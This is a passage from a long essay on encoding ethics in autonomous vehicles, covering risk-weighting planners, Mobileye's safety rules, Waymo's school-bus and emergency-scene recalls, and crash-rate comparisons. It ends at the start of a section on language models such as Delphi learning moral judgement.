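4. Responsibility. Give each road user a number *r*, from 0 up to but not including 1, for their responsibility for the danger. Multiply each risk by its *r* and add up the results to get *J*<sub>R</sub>.
5. Maximum acceptable risk. Reject any path whose risk is above a limit, *R*<sub>max</sub>, unless every path is.

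The first four principles form a single cost. With a correction from Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, his doctoral dissertation, it is

*J* = *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>E</sub>*J*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>*J*<sub>M</sub> − (*w*<sub>B</sub>/*n*)*J*<sub>R</sub>

where each *w* is a weight. In ordinary driving, the planner adds costs for discomfort and delay. If every path exceeds the limit, it ignores those and minimises *J* alone.

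Geisslinger uses three hypothetical choices to explain why no single principle is enough. A planner that only minimised total risk would give one person a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm rather than give two people each a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6. A planner that only sought equality would inflict the greatest harm on two people for certain rather than expose one of them to a 10% chance of a slight injury. A planner that only followed the worst-case principle would inflict harms of 0.6 and 0.5 for certain rather than give both people a 50% chance of the greatest harm. The equality example is decisive, but the worst-case example isn't. If the greatest harm means death, many people would accept a certain injury to avoid a 50% chance of dying.

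### The weights decide

Suppose a car has to pass between a pedestrian at the kerb and an oncoming truck. Path A runs closer to the pedestrian and path B closer to the truck. The numbers below are invented and much higher than in normal driving. For simplicity, they leave out the truck driver.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's risk | 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 | 0.0125 × 0.8 = 0.010 |
| Passenger's risk | 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 | 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.009 |
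| Total risk | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| *J*<sub>B</sub> (average risk) | 0.009 | 0.0095 |
| *J*<sub>E</sub> (difference) | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| *J*<sub>M</sub> (worst case) | 0.8<sup>*γ*</sup> | 0.8<sup>*γ*</sup> |

Path A has the lower total risk, but path B shares the risk more equally. Moving from A to B lowers the pedestrian's risk by 0.006 and raises the passenger's by 0.007. The worst-case term doesn't separate the paths, because it ignores probability and the greatest harm is 0.8 on both. With equal weights, the planner chooses B. It chooses A only if

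0.0005*w*<sub>B</sub> > 0.013*w*<sub>E</sub>

which means that total risk must have more than 26 times the weight of equality. Nothing in the formula shows whether 26 is too much. The passenger has a reason to want a high ratio and the pedestrian has a reason to want a low one.

Suppose the pedestrian has stepped out against a red light. The planner works out where each road user could legally go, and counts a road user as responsible for a possible collision outside that area. If *r* is 0.5 for this pedestrian, the planner leaves half of the pedestrian's risk out of the total, and chooses path A once the ratio of the weights is above 6.5. Geisslinger and colleagues think this is fair, and that it would discourage people from walking in front of cars they know will stop. They also give every motor vehicle a small *r* because of the danger its mass creates. They leave the value of *r* for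 each kind of violation to future research, and it is unclear whether German law allows a car to take jaywalking into account.

The 2022 version of the formula doesn't divide *J*<sub>R</sub> by *n*, a small mistake that anyone who reads the formula can find. In a scene with ten road users, the first and last terms together would then reward the car for endangering anyone whose *r* is above 0.1. The researchers had meant to rule this out, and Geisslinger's later formula does, since a responsible person's risk always adds to the cost.

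The limit on acceptable risk can override all the weights. If the limit were 0.015 for each person, the planner would reject path A before comparing any costs. In the researchers' own example, the limit keeps a car behind a cyclist when overtaking would be too dangerous. They don't propose a value for the limit. They suggest the safety of today's human drivers as a first indication, but expect the public to demand considerably more of a machine.

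### Two thousand simulated scenes

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenes from cities, country roads and motorways in places including the United States, Europe and China. Some scenes reproduce real traffic, and others are artificial and designed to be dangerous. The researchers gave the principles equal weights as an example, but left out responsibility because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. They compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignores risk.

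Most of the risks were close to zero with every planner, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. Taking risk into account lowered it for everyone. The car faced about the same risk with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, while other road users faced clearly less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The risk to those two groups fell by more than the risk to the car rose. They still faced more risk than anyone else because collisions hurt them more.

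These results are weaker evidence than they appear, since the researchers measured risk with the same model that the planner uses to minimise it. The simulated crashes are a more independent check, and in them road users outside the car suffered similar total harm under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to the small number of crashes and to inaccuracies in the risk model. They may be right, but avoiding most crashes also serves a selfish planner's goal, so the ethical planner may make less difference to injuries than to estimated risks. In February 2023, the Technical University of Munich said that it planned to test the software on the road in a research vehicle named EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

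### Nine questions for three weights

Even when all the weights are equal, whoever picks *γ* decides how much the worst case matters. Typical risks in the worked example are around 0.01, but the greatest harm is 0.8, so the worst-case term would be much larger than the others if *γ* were 1. With *γ* at 20, a harm of 0.8 shrinks to about 0.012 and a harm of 0.7 to less than 0.001.

Geisslinger designed an online survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment, to derive the three weights from people's choices. It doesn't mention cars, ages or occupations. Each of its nine questions offers two options, which assign two strangers different chances of different harms. This is his sample question, with the costs added:

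| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 80% chance of harm 0.6 | 70% chance of harm 0.4 |
| Second person | No risk | 20% chance of harm 1.0 |
| Average risk | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Difference in risk | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Greatest harm | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The average risk is the same, equality favours B by 0.4, and the worst case favours A by 0.4. Someone who picks B must therefore give equality more weight than the worst case. Nine such answers narrow the weights to a small range. If the answers contradict one another, a computer looks for the weights that fit them best. A poor fit suggests that the person was inconsistent or that the three principles don't describe how they think.

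Fitting three weights to nine answers is much more reliable than fitting 23 to about 14, as Noothigattu and colleagues did, but the survey can't reveal a principle its designer left out. It also uses the greatest harm without the power *γ*, so an engineer has to decide how to apply the result to a real planner. Geisslinger appeals to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people choose fairly if they don't know which position they will occupy. Unlike Rawls's choosers, however, the survey's participants are spectators who don't expect to live with the result.

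### Duties instead of trade-offs

Some engineers have avoided weighing one person's risk against another's. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out the approach of Mobileye, the company whose chips Mois Navon worked on. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is an interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. It has five rules:

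1. A car must not hit another from behind.
2. It must not cut in recklessly.
3. It must not take the right of way when others fail to give it.
4. It must be careful where visibility is poor.
5. It must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

The researchers turn the first rule into a safe distance. They assume that the car in front suddenly brakes hard and that the car behind takes a moment to respond, during which it may even be accelerating. The distance is

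*v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*B*)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the response time and *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during it. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, and the front car brakes at no more than *B*. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared (invented values), the safe distance is about 40 metres.

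When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake after its response time until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed with theorem-proving software that the model prevents collisions along the direction of travel. Mobileye wanted a proof because its target was no more than one death per billion hours. Showing that by mileage alone would take about 30 billion miles, which would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software.

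The proof holds only if the assumption about *B* does, and that assumption is a judgement about what drivers may reasonably expect of one another. Raising *B* from 8 to 10 lengthens the safe distance to about 45 metres. With no upper limit on *B*, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and keep 65 metres away, which would bring busy roads to a halt. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets the model as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, and points out that the boundary between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a society accepts.

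Responsibility-Sensitive Safety gives little guidance when someone will be hurt whatever the car does. Its fifth rule doesn't require a car to swerve away from five pedestrians into one, because swerving would cause another accident. Geisslinger also cites early research suggesting that cars relying only on responsibility rules might put avoiding blame ahead of preventing accidents. The fifth rule reduces that danger, but only when the car can avoid an accident without causing another. The two approaches can be combined. Duties would rule out some paths, much as *R*<sub>max</sub> already does in the Munich planner, and a cost function would choose among the rest.

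### When a driver, a cyclist and a policymaker disagree

Most ethical choices on the road involve inconvenience as well as injury. Researchers at Delft University of Technology study these choices using the idea of meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the people it affects. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving and showed them a video of an automated car behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The road had a double yellow line, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had a meeting to get to.

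The specialists gave thirteen kinds of reason in their comments on this case and on driving in general, including safety, legality, efficiency, comfort and local custom. Only one specialist, an expert on the law, said that the car should stay behind the cyclist, while several thought it should cross the line and overtake. Nearly all of them put safety first, but safety supported both answers, because some thought that overtaking was dangerous and others thought that a car crawling along behind a cyclist would stress the cyclist and disrupt traffic. The specialists cared about legality unless it conflicted with something more important. Participants in Reed and colleagues' workshops were much stricter about the law. The Delft specialists came from the researchers' professional networks and from referrals, so their tolerance of breaking the law may not be typical.

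Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, turned some of these reasons into a program that monitors a planner. It calculates a score from 0 to 1 for each of three people: a driver who wants to arrive, a cyclist who wants space and a policymaker who wants the car in its lane. The driver's score stays at 1 for the first 10 seconds spent within 12 metres of the cyclist. After *t* seconds it is

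*e*^(−0.2(*t* − 10))

which gives 0.67 at 12 seconds. The cyclist's score falls if the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if it stays there for more than 5 seconds. If anyone's score drops below 0.7, the program tells the planner to look for a new path.

In a simulation without this supervisor, the car followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after about 11.5 seconds. The planner then found a path across the line, and the car arrived after 18 seconds. Normally the planner puts such a high cost on forbidden areas that it treats them almost as obstacles. When the supervisor intervenes, the planner can lower that cost temporarily so that the car doesn't wait forever. In the formula for the branch in the road, this would be like cutting the weight on the double line from 50 to 5 once the car had waited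 long enough.

But the supervisor only detects that somebody's reasons are going unmet. By the researchers' formula, a car two metres over the line scores 0.67 for the policymaker, which is also below the threshold. The program can't determine whether the driver's complaint or the policymaker's matters more, and the researchers say it doesn't resolve conflicts between values. It also doesn't assess whether a hill might be hiding an oncoming car.

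*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) then compares four paths: passing the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind. Each path's score is a weighted sum of how well it suits the three people. With equal weights, the small-gap pass scored highest and staying behind scored lowest, but small changes in the weights could change which path scored highest.

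With equal weights, the planner chooses to pass the cyclist closely, which should worry anyone who cycles. Passing closely saves the driver time and keeps the car nearer its own lane, so it suits two of the three people reasonably well. But only the cyclist is likely to be injured if something goes wrong, and the specialists in the interviews had put safety first. The researchers added a factor that penalises unequal weights, so that nobody's reasons are ignored. But for any given set of weights, it multiplies all four paths' scores by the same number, so it can't change which path scores best. If one person's weight is zero, all four paths score zero.

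### What people have to supply

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the Munich planner soon after its publication. According to Suryana and Rahmani's team, they objected that the planner doesn't make clear how its designers selected the principles, how it resolves conflicts between them or how its decisions fit the law and public expectations. The complaint about conflicts is only partly fair, because the formula resolves them through weights that anyone can inspect, although it doesn't justify those weights. The selection of principles is more open to challenge. A rabbi who follows the Hazon Ish, for example, would want the formula to include a term for the kind of act the car performs, which it lacks.

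Even so, these methods formalise much. People who disagree about how much risk a passenger should bear can accept the same formula and argue about its weights, which is easier to do in public than arguing about intuitions. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights open for different countries, cultures or even individuals, and call for a social consensus on them. People also have to choose *γ*, *r*, *R*<sub>max</sub>, the braking limits in Mobileye's model and the Delft threshold of 0.7, because the mathematics doesn't determine them.

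The Munich researchers accept that human drivers act mostly on instinct and don't calculate risks as their planner does, and they see no reason for a car to copy them. The difference matters most when a situation contains something the formula has no term for. Geisslinger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, who contrasts a pedestrian who runs into the road out of carelessness with one running for his life. Their planner would treat both as responsible for breaking the same traffic rule. A programmer could add an exception for people being chased, but only after thinking of the case, whereas a driver who had never thought of it might understand at once on seeing the pursuer.

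## Waymo at school buses and emergency scenes

Kauppinen's fleeing pedestrian is imaginary, but real drivers often meet scenes that no programmer planned for. If driverless cars lack something that people have, it should show in those scenes. Most of the evidence is about Waymo, because federal agencies have published detailed accounts of its cars' mistakes.

A mistake on the road can have several causes, and they don't all support the inheritance argument. If a car drives past a stopped school bus, its software may not have detected the flashing lights (a failure of perception), or may have expected the bus to pull away (prediction). It may have treated the lights as a reason to pause, without registering that they require all drivers to wait for the children (social understanding). Or it may have got all this right and given the children's safety too little weight. Only the last is plainly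 a failure of moral judgement, although McDowell, who thought of virtue as a kind of perception, might add the third.

### A year of school buses

In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street towards a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near the students getting off, and away down the other side. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that a local television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus that month. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA judged in its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), that similar incidents had probably happened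 before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

Schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the Austin school district's police, told the Texas Tribune (2026) that the district met Waymo in November and asked it to stop running cars while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo refused, and at first rejected the district's view that the cars were a threat to students.

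Waymo installed new software in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In early December it announced a recall, which for software means an update. Waymo said the fix was sufficient and that it would not suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

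The violations continued, and by March 2026 the Austin district had issued 25 tickets since August 2025. Pickford said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning, and that was concerning to us."

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix had been adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) summarises the regulator's filing. NHTSA wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, but the total is not public. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true, because the later incidents may have happened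 over the winter, and a car can pass a bus without getting a ticket.

### A rule in the wrong order

Waymo explained the original fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

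According to this account, the cars detected the bus and began to respond correctly. Then the software made a wrong prediction and prioritized making way for a bus over waiting for its passengers. The fix reverses that order. Stopping for a school bus is a written rule, and programmers can write down the ranking as easily as the rule, so this failure is weak evidence that morality can't be encoded. The difficulty is the same as with the Torah's unranked rules, except that Waymo's engineers discovered the conflict after the cars were on the road.

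A person would be unlikely to make this mistake, because anyone who sees children getting off a bus knows why it has stopped. The mistake therefore also suggests a gap in social understanding. The filing doesn't show whether the software represents why a bus has stopped or only that it has stopped.

A later incident had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a bus stopped in Austin with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, a fourth vehicle passed. The assistant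 answered "No", the Waymo car drove on, and the vehicle behind followed it.

The software evidently could not identify the scene with confidence, and it sent the right question to a person, who answered incorrectly for reasons the Board has not yet established. Five other vehicles, presumably driven by people, also passed the bus. Those drivers had whatever moral sense evolution and culture provide, but they did not wait for the children.

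Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't give those rates, so we can't use it to tell whether Waymo's cars do so more often for each bus they meet. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, writes that people do it by the thousands, but that can't be turned into a rate without the number of encounters. He also argues that software errors are easier to fix, since one update can correct thousands of cars, whereas a driver who passes a bus may never learn. But the August 2025 update spread the fault through the fleet in the same way, which Rabbi Abraham had worried about.

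### Ambulances, flares and a raised hand

In a letter of 8 July 2026 to developers of driverless cars, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. The agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. It called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". It added that human drivers who obstruct emergency workers can face fines or jail.

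Shepardson (2026), in *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, observed that the letter named no companies or incidents, but press reports name some. In late May, a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six emergencies, up to March, in which emergency workers had to take control of a Waymo car.

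The best-known case happened in Austin on 1 March 2026, after a gunman killed three people and injured 15. A Waymo car blocked the street as an ambulance tried to reach the scene, and the ambulance driver had to look for another route. A police officer got into the car and drove it into a parking garage within two minutes of arriving. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), Austin's emergency medical service said the car "did briefly interfere with access for one ambulance" but that patient care did not suffer significantly.

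CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* reports that, according to Waymo, the car immediately began a U-turn to clear the way. If so, the software recognised the ambulance and chose a sensible aim but failed to achieve it on a crowded street. The video shows the car inching forward without getting clear, which fits Waymo's account but would also fit software that had not recognised the emergency. Nobody has published the software's records, so the public can't tell which explanation is correct.

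No one involved in these cases doubts that cars should let ambulances through, and any programmer could give that aim a very high weight in the planner's scoring of possible paths. But the weight doesn't help a car that can't find a way to move, or can't tell that a street full of flares and parked patrol cars is closed. The failure to recognise flares or smoke looks like a perception failure. Driving into an emergency scene might be a failure of perception or of social understanding, and the letter doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

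Police gestures are a harder test than school buses because much of their meaning depends on the situation. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they might not stay stopped for an officer's hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company had corrected the fault before filing the recall. The cars could stop at the signal, so they had detected it at least once. A person understands that a raised hand means "wait until I tell you otherwise", even if the officer then lowers it and turns to face the other traffic. The software may have lacked that understanding, or it may have lost sight of the officer behind a van. A formula for crossing a double line can include a term for an officer's directions, as the one for the branch in the road eventually did, but most of the difficulty lies in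 finding the value of that term.

The second recall, of the same vehicles, concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. In a separate episode, police were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars weave slowly across every lane with their lights on. A Waymo car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, mainly because they kept entering construction zones where people were working, and Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide. At the end of November, the company had no other remedy.

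In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes meeting his first rolling roadblock after moving to California. He had never heard of one and was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police, because an officer swerving with lights flashing probably doesn't want to be passed. He argues that driving depends as much on social behaviour as on rules, since people wave one another through junctions and improvise an order when the traffic lights fail. His response to the roadblock is the strongest evidence from the road that people have something the cars lack, because he worked out what strangers wanted from him in a situation that no rule he knew covered.

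Even here the diagnosis isn't certain. An earlier recall, in July 2026, also concerned construction zones. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributed the fault to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first would be a mistake in setting priorities and the second a mistake in perception. Waymo either didn't know which had happened or had seen both.

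### Fewer crashes than people

The same fleet crashes far less often than human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, compared the two from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reported crashes per mile.

Comparing driverless cars fairly with human drivers is difficult because companies had to report any contact at all, including a car struck by the arm of a parking gate, while people don't report many real crashes. The researchers started with 1,692 company reports, removed duplicates, and excluded incidents that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or involved a person driving. They read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, ignoring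 the cost of the car's sensors and the company's fame. They counted every "maybe" as a yes. That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles. For human drivers, they used police records and mileage estimates from the same urban areas, leaving out freeways because Waymo's cars did not yet drive there without a human.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
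|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo's mix of cities makes almost no difference to the comparison. Multiplying each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there gives about 192 expected crashes, and Waymo's total of 64 is 67% lower. The types of street it drove on within each city might still affect the result. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, which suggests that its cars spent more time on slow streets. The researchers' judgements about what people would report are also subjective, although other methods have given similar results.

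Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to the 79% in Waymo's own analysis, which Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes. Part of this reduction is because about half the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside to hurt. The lack of fatal crashes is weak evidence of safety, because the human rate predicts only about 1.1 over that distance, and a fleet no safer than people would have a one-in-three chance of having none. The data on people outside cars are just as limited. Waymo had one crash with a pedestrian, when the human rate predicts about four, and three with cyclists, when it predicts two or three.

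More important here, the study's data end in 2024, before the school-bus fault existed. The study also counts only crashes, so a car could pass every school bus in Austin without affecting the results, as long as it didn't crash. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than people's does not make a car "safe". Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver would be a more demanding comparison. The institute's president, David Harkey, said in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

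### A child between two cars

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and hurried across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. It braked but still hit her. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

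Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. The company said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The model comes from research on how quickly attentive people respond when a crash is imminent, which Waymo described in *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022).

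The claim is plausible, because software has no foot to move to a brake pedal. But it concerns what happened after the girl appeared, whereas a careful driver outside a school at drop-off time may already have slowed down. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. A car that brakes equally hard over the same distance always loses the same amount from the square of its speed. Going from 17 mph to 6 takes off 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph the car would have had only 15² = 225 to lose, so it would have stopped before reaching her. The limit had been 15 mph until about 40 feet before the point of impact. (This assumes that she would have stepped out at the same distance from the car.)

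In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA says it is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, compared the car with ordinary drivers in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit near schools, many people don't, and a faster car would have hurt the child more. So the car may well have done better than a typical driver and worse than a very careful one.

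Perception seems to have worked. Prediction failed if the software did not treat a queue of cars outside a school as a sign that children might appear between them, but neither agency has reported whether it did. Of all these incidents, this one comes closest to a moral question, because choosing how slowly to pass a school means deciding how much delay to accept for a small reduction in danger to children, and this car had no passenger to delay. But if 17 mph was too fast, the people who set the car's speed made that misjudgement months earlier, and they could correct it by setting a lower speed.

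### Testing cars for common sense

None of these incidents resembles a trolley problem. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020) argued that such dilemmas are too contrived to guide engineering or policy. In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (2021), De Freitas, Censi and colleagues proposed testing driverless cars for common sense instead, because they think the cars, unlike people who pass a driving test, probably should not be presumed to have it.

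*Driverless dilemmas*, from Inside Autonomous Vehicles, describes researchers who want cars to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable, or SPRUCE for short. Uniform means treating similar situations alike, and explainable means that people can follow why the car did what it did. The researchers don't expect every scene to have a single right answer. A car might put safety first, traffic rules second and traffic flow third, but it would also need a way to decide when to break a rule and by how much.

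A car that stops for a school bus and then drives round it is neither predictable nor reasonable, so tests of this kind would target the right faults. An examiner could raise a hand to stop the car, turn away for half a minute and see whether it stays put. Asking whether the car would kill a doctor or a homeless person if it had to hit one of them would have revealed nothing about any of the incidents involving Waymo's cars.

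NHTSA wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and tests to measure them, according to Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026). NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first performance standards. Morrison, the agency's head, wants standards so objective that a manufacturer can know "with certainty" whether a car meets them. That is hard to reconcile with testing common sense, which people need most in situations nobody has specified. A company that knew every test scene in advance could train its cars to pass only those. Regulators could reduce the problem by drawing scenes at random from a large collection and adding new ones after each incident.

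### Whether safe driving needs moral judgement

Avoiding ordinary crashes doesn't seem to require human-like moral judgement. Waymo's cars crashed about a third as often as human drivers did, though nobody has shown that the cars make moral judgements as people do. Human drivers have that judgement, yet they still text at the wheel and drive past stopped school buses.

The remaining failures come mostly from not understanding what people are doing, which partly supports the inheritance argument. If Railton is right, children learn to read people by living among them, and a car has not done this. But this shows only that machines are still worse than humans at reading people, not that they cannot have moral judgement. Engineers can work on how well cars read people one incident at a time.

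A better argument for something like human feeling is that concern makes people look for options they would otherwise never consider. A driver who hears a siren and worries about whoever needs the ambulance will mount the kerb, reverse into a driveway or wind down the window and ask what to do. Giving a high weight to clearing the road only changes how a planner ranks the options it has already generated. How much this matters in practice is hard to know, because nobody has published a count of how often human drivers block ambulances, or for how long.

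*Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (phronesis is Greek for practical wisdom) accepts that everyday traffic calls for judgement sensitive to context. But it recommends training cars only to behave as if they were virtuous, because requiring real virtue would set the bar too high. That seems the right standard for a car. It requires the car to reach the same verdicts as people but not for the same reasons, and people must still decide how fast a virtuous car would drive past a school.

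## Language models that learn moral judgement from text

A language model learns from text such as advice columns, court rulings, sermons, novels and complaints about neighbours, which is full of opinions about how people behave. Recorded driving, by contrast, shows a self-driving car what drivers did but not what anyone thought of it. In the first stage of training, the language model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training process adjusts the model's settings to reduce its errors. To continue "She secretly read her sister's diary, which was", it helps to have learned how people feel about reading other people's diaries, and the model can learn this without anyone stating a rule about diaries.

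Learning from text therefore gets around step 3 of the inheritance argument. Even if nobody can write human morality down as rules, people have written down an enormous number of moral judgements, usually for other reasons. But this record is incomplete, because people seldom write down what everyone around them finds obvious, and some societies have put far more text online than others. Researchers can test how much the omissions matter, and many have tried. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models.

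### Delphi's 1.7 million judgements

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, in the United States, put a program called Delphi online. Visitors typed in an action and got back a short verdict, such as "it's rude". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports more than four million queries. Oren Etzioni, one of the researchers, had argued four years earlier that cars need no ethics of their own.

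The team started with a language model that already had extra training in common-sense questions. They trained it further on the Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, made mostly by educated white Americans doing paid online tasks. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the study's journal version, gives two reasons for using examples instead of rules. First, abstract rules conflict in real situations. If someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, a rule against lying and a rule against hurting loved ones give opposite answers. Second, whoever writes the rules puts their own morality into them, and using a large collection of other people's judgements reduces that influence. John Rawls had proposed a similar method in 1951, which was to collect many people's judgements on many cases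 and look for the pattern behind them.

In a test on 1,000 situations that were not in its training data, Delphi scored 92.8%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% when the researchers first showed it some sample judgements, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without samples. The comparison favours Delphi, because the test situations came from the same collections as its training data and many were easy. A more informative result is that Delphi still scored 86.9% when trained on only a thousandth of the examples, about 1,700 judgements, presumably because it had already learned most of what it needed from ordinary text.

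Delphi's verdicts also changed with the context. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It judged throwing a ball okay but throwing a meatball rude. The researchers wrote 259 situations of this kind, adding details that might alter the verdict. Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, and it moved by the right amount 74.5% of the time. Delphi handled many of the reversals that particularists such as Dancy emphasise, although nobody had listed them.

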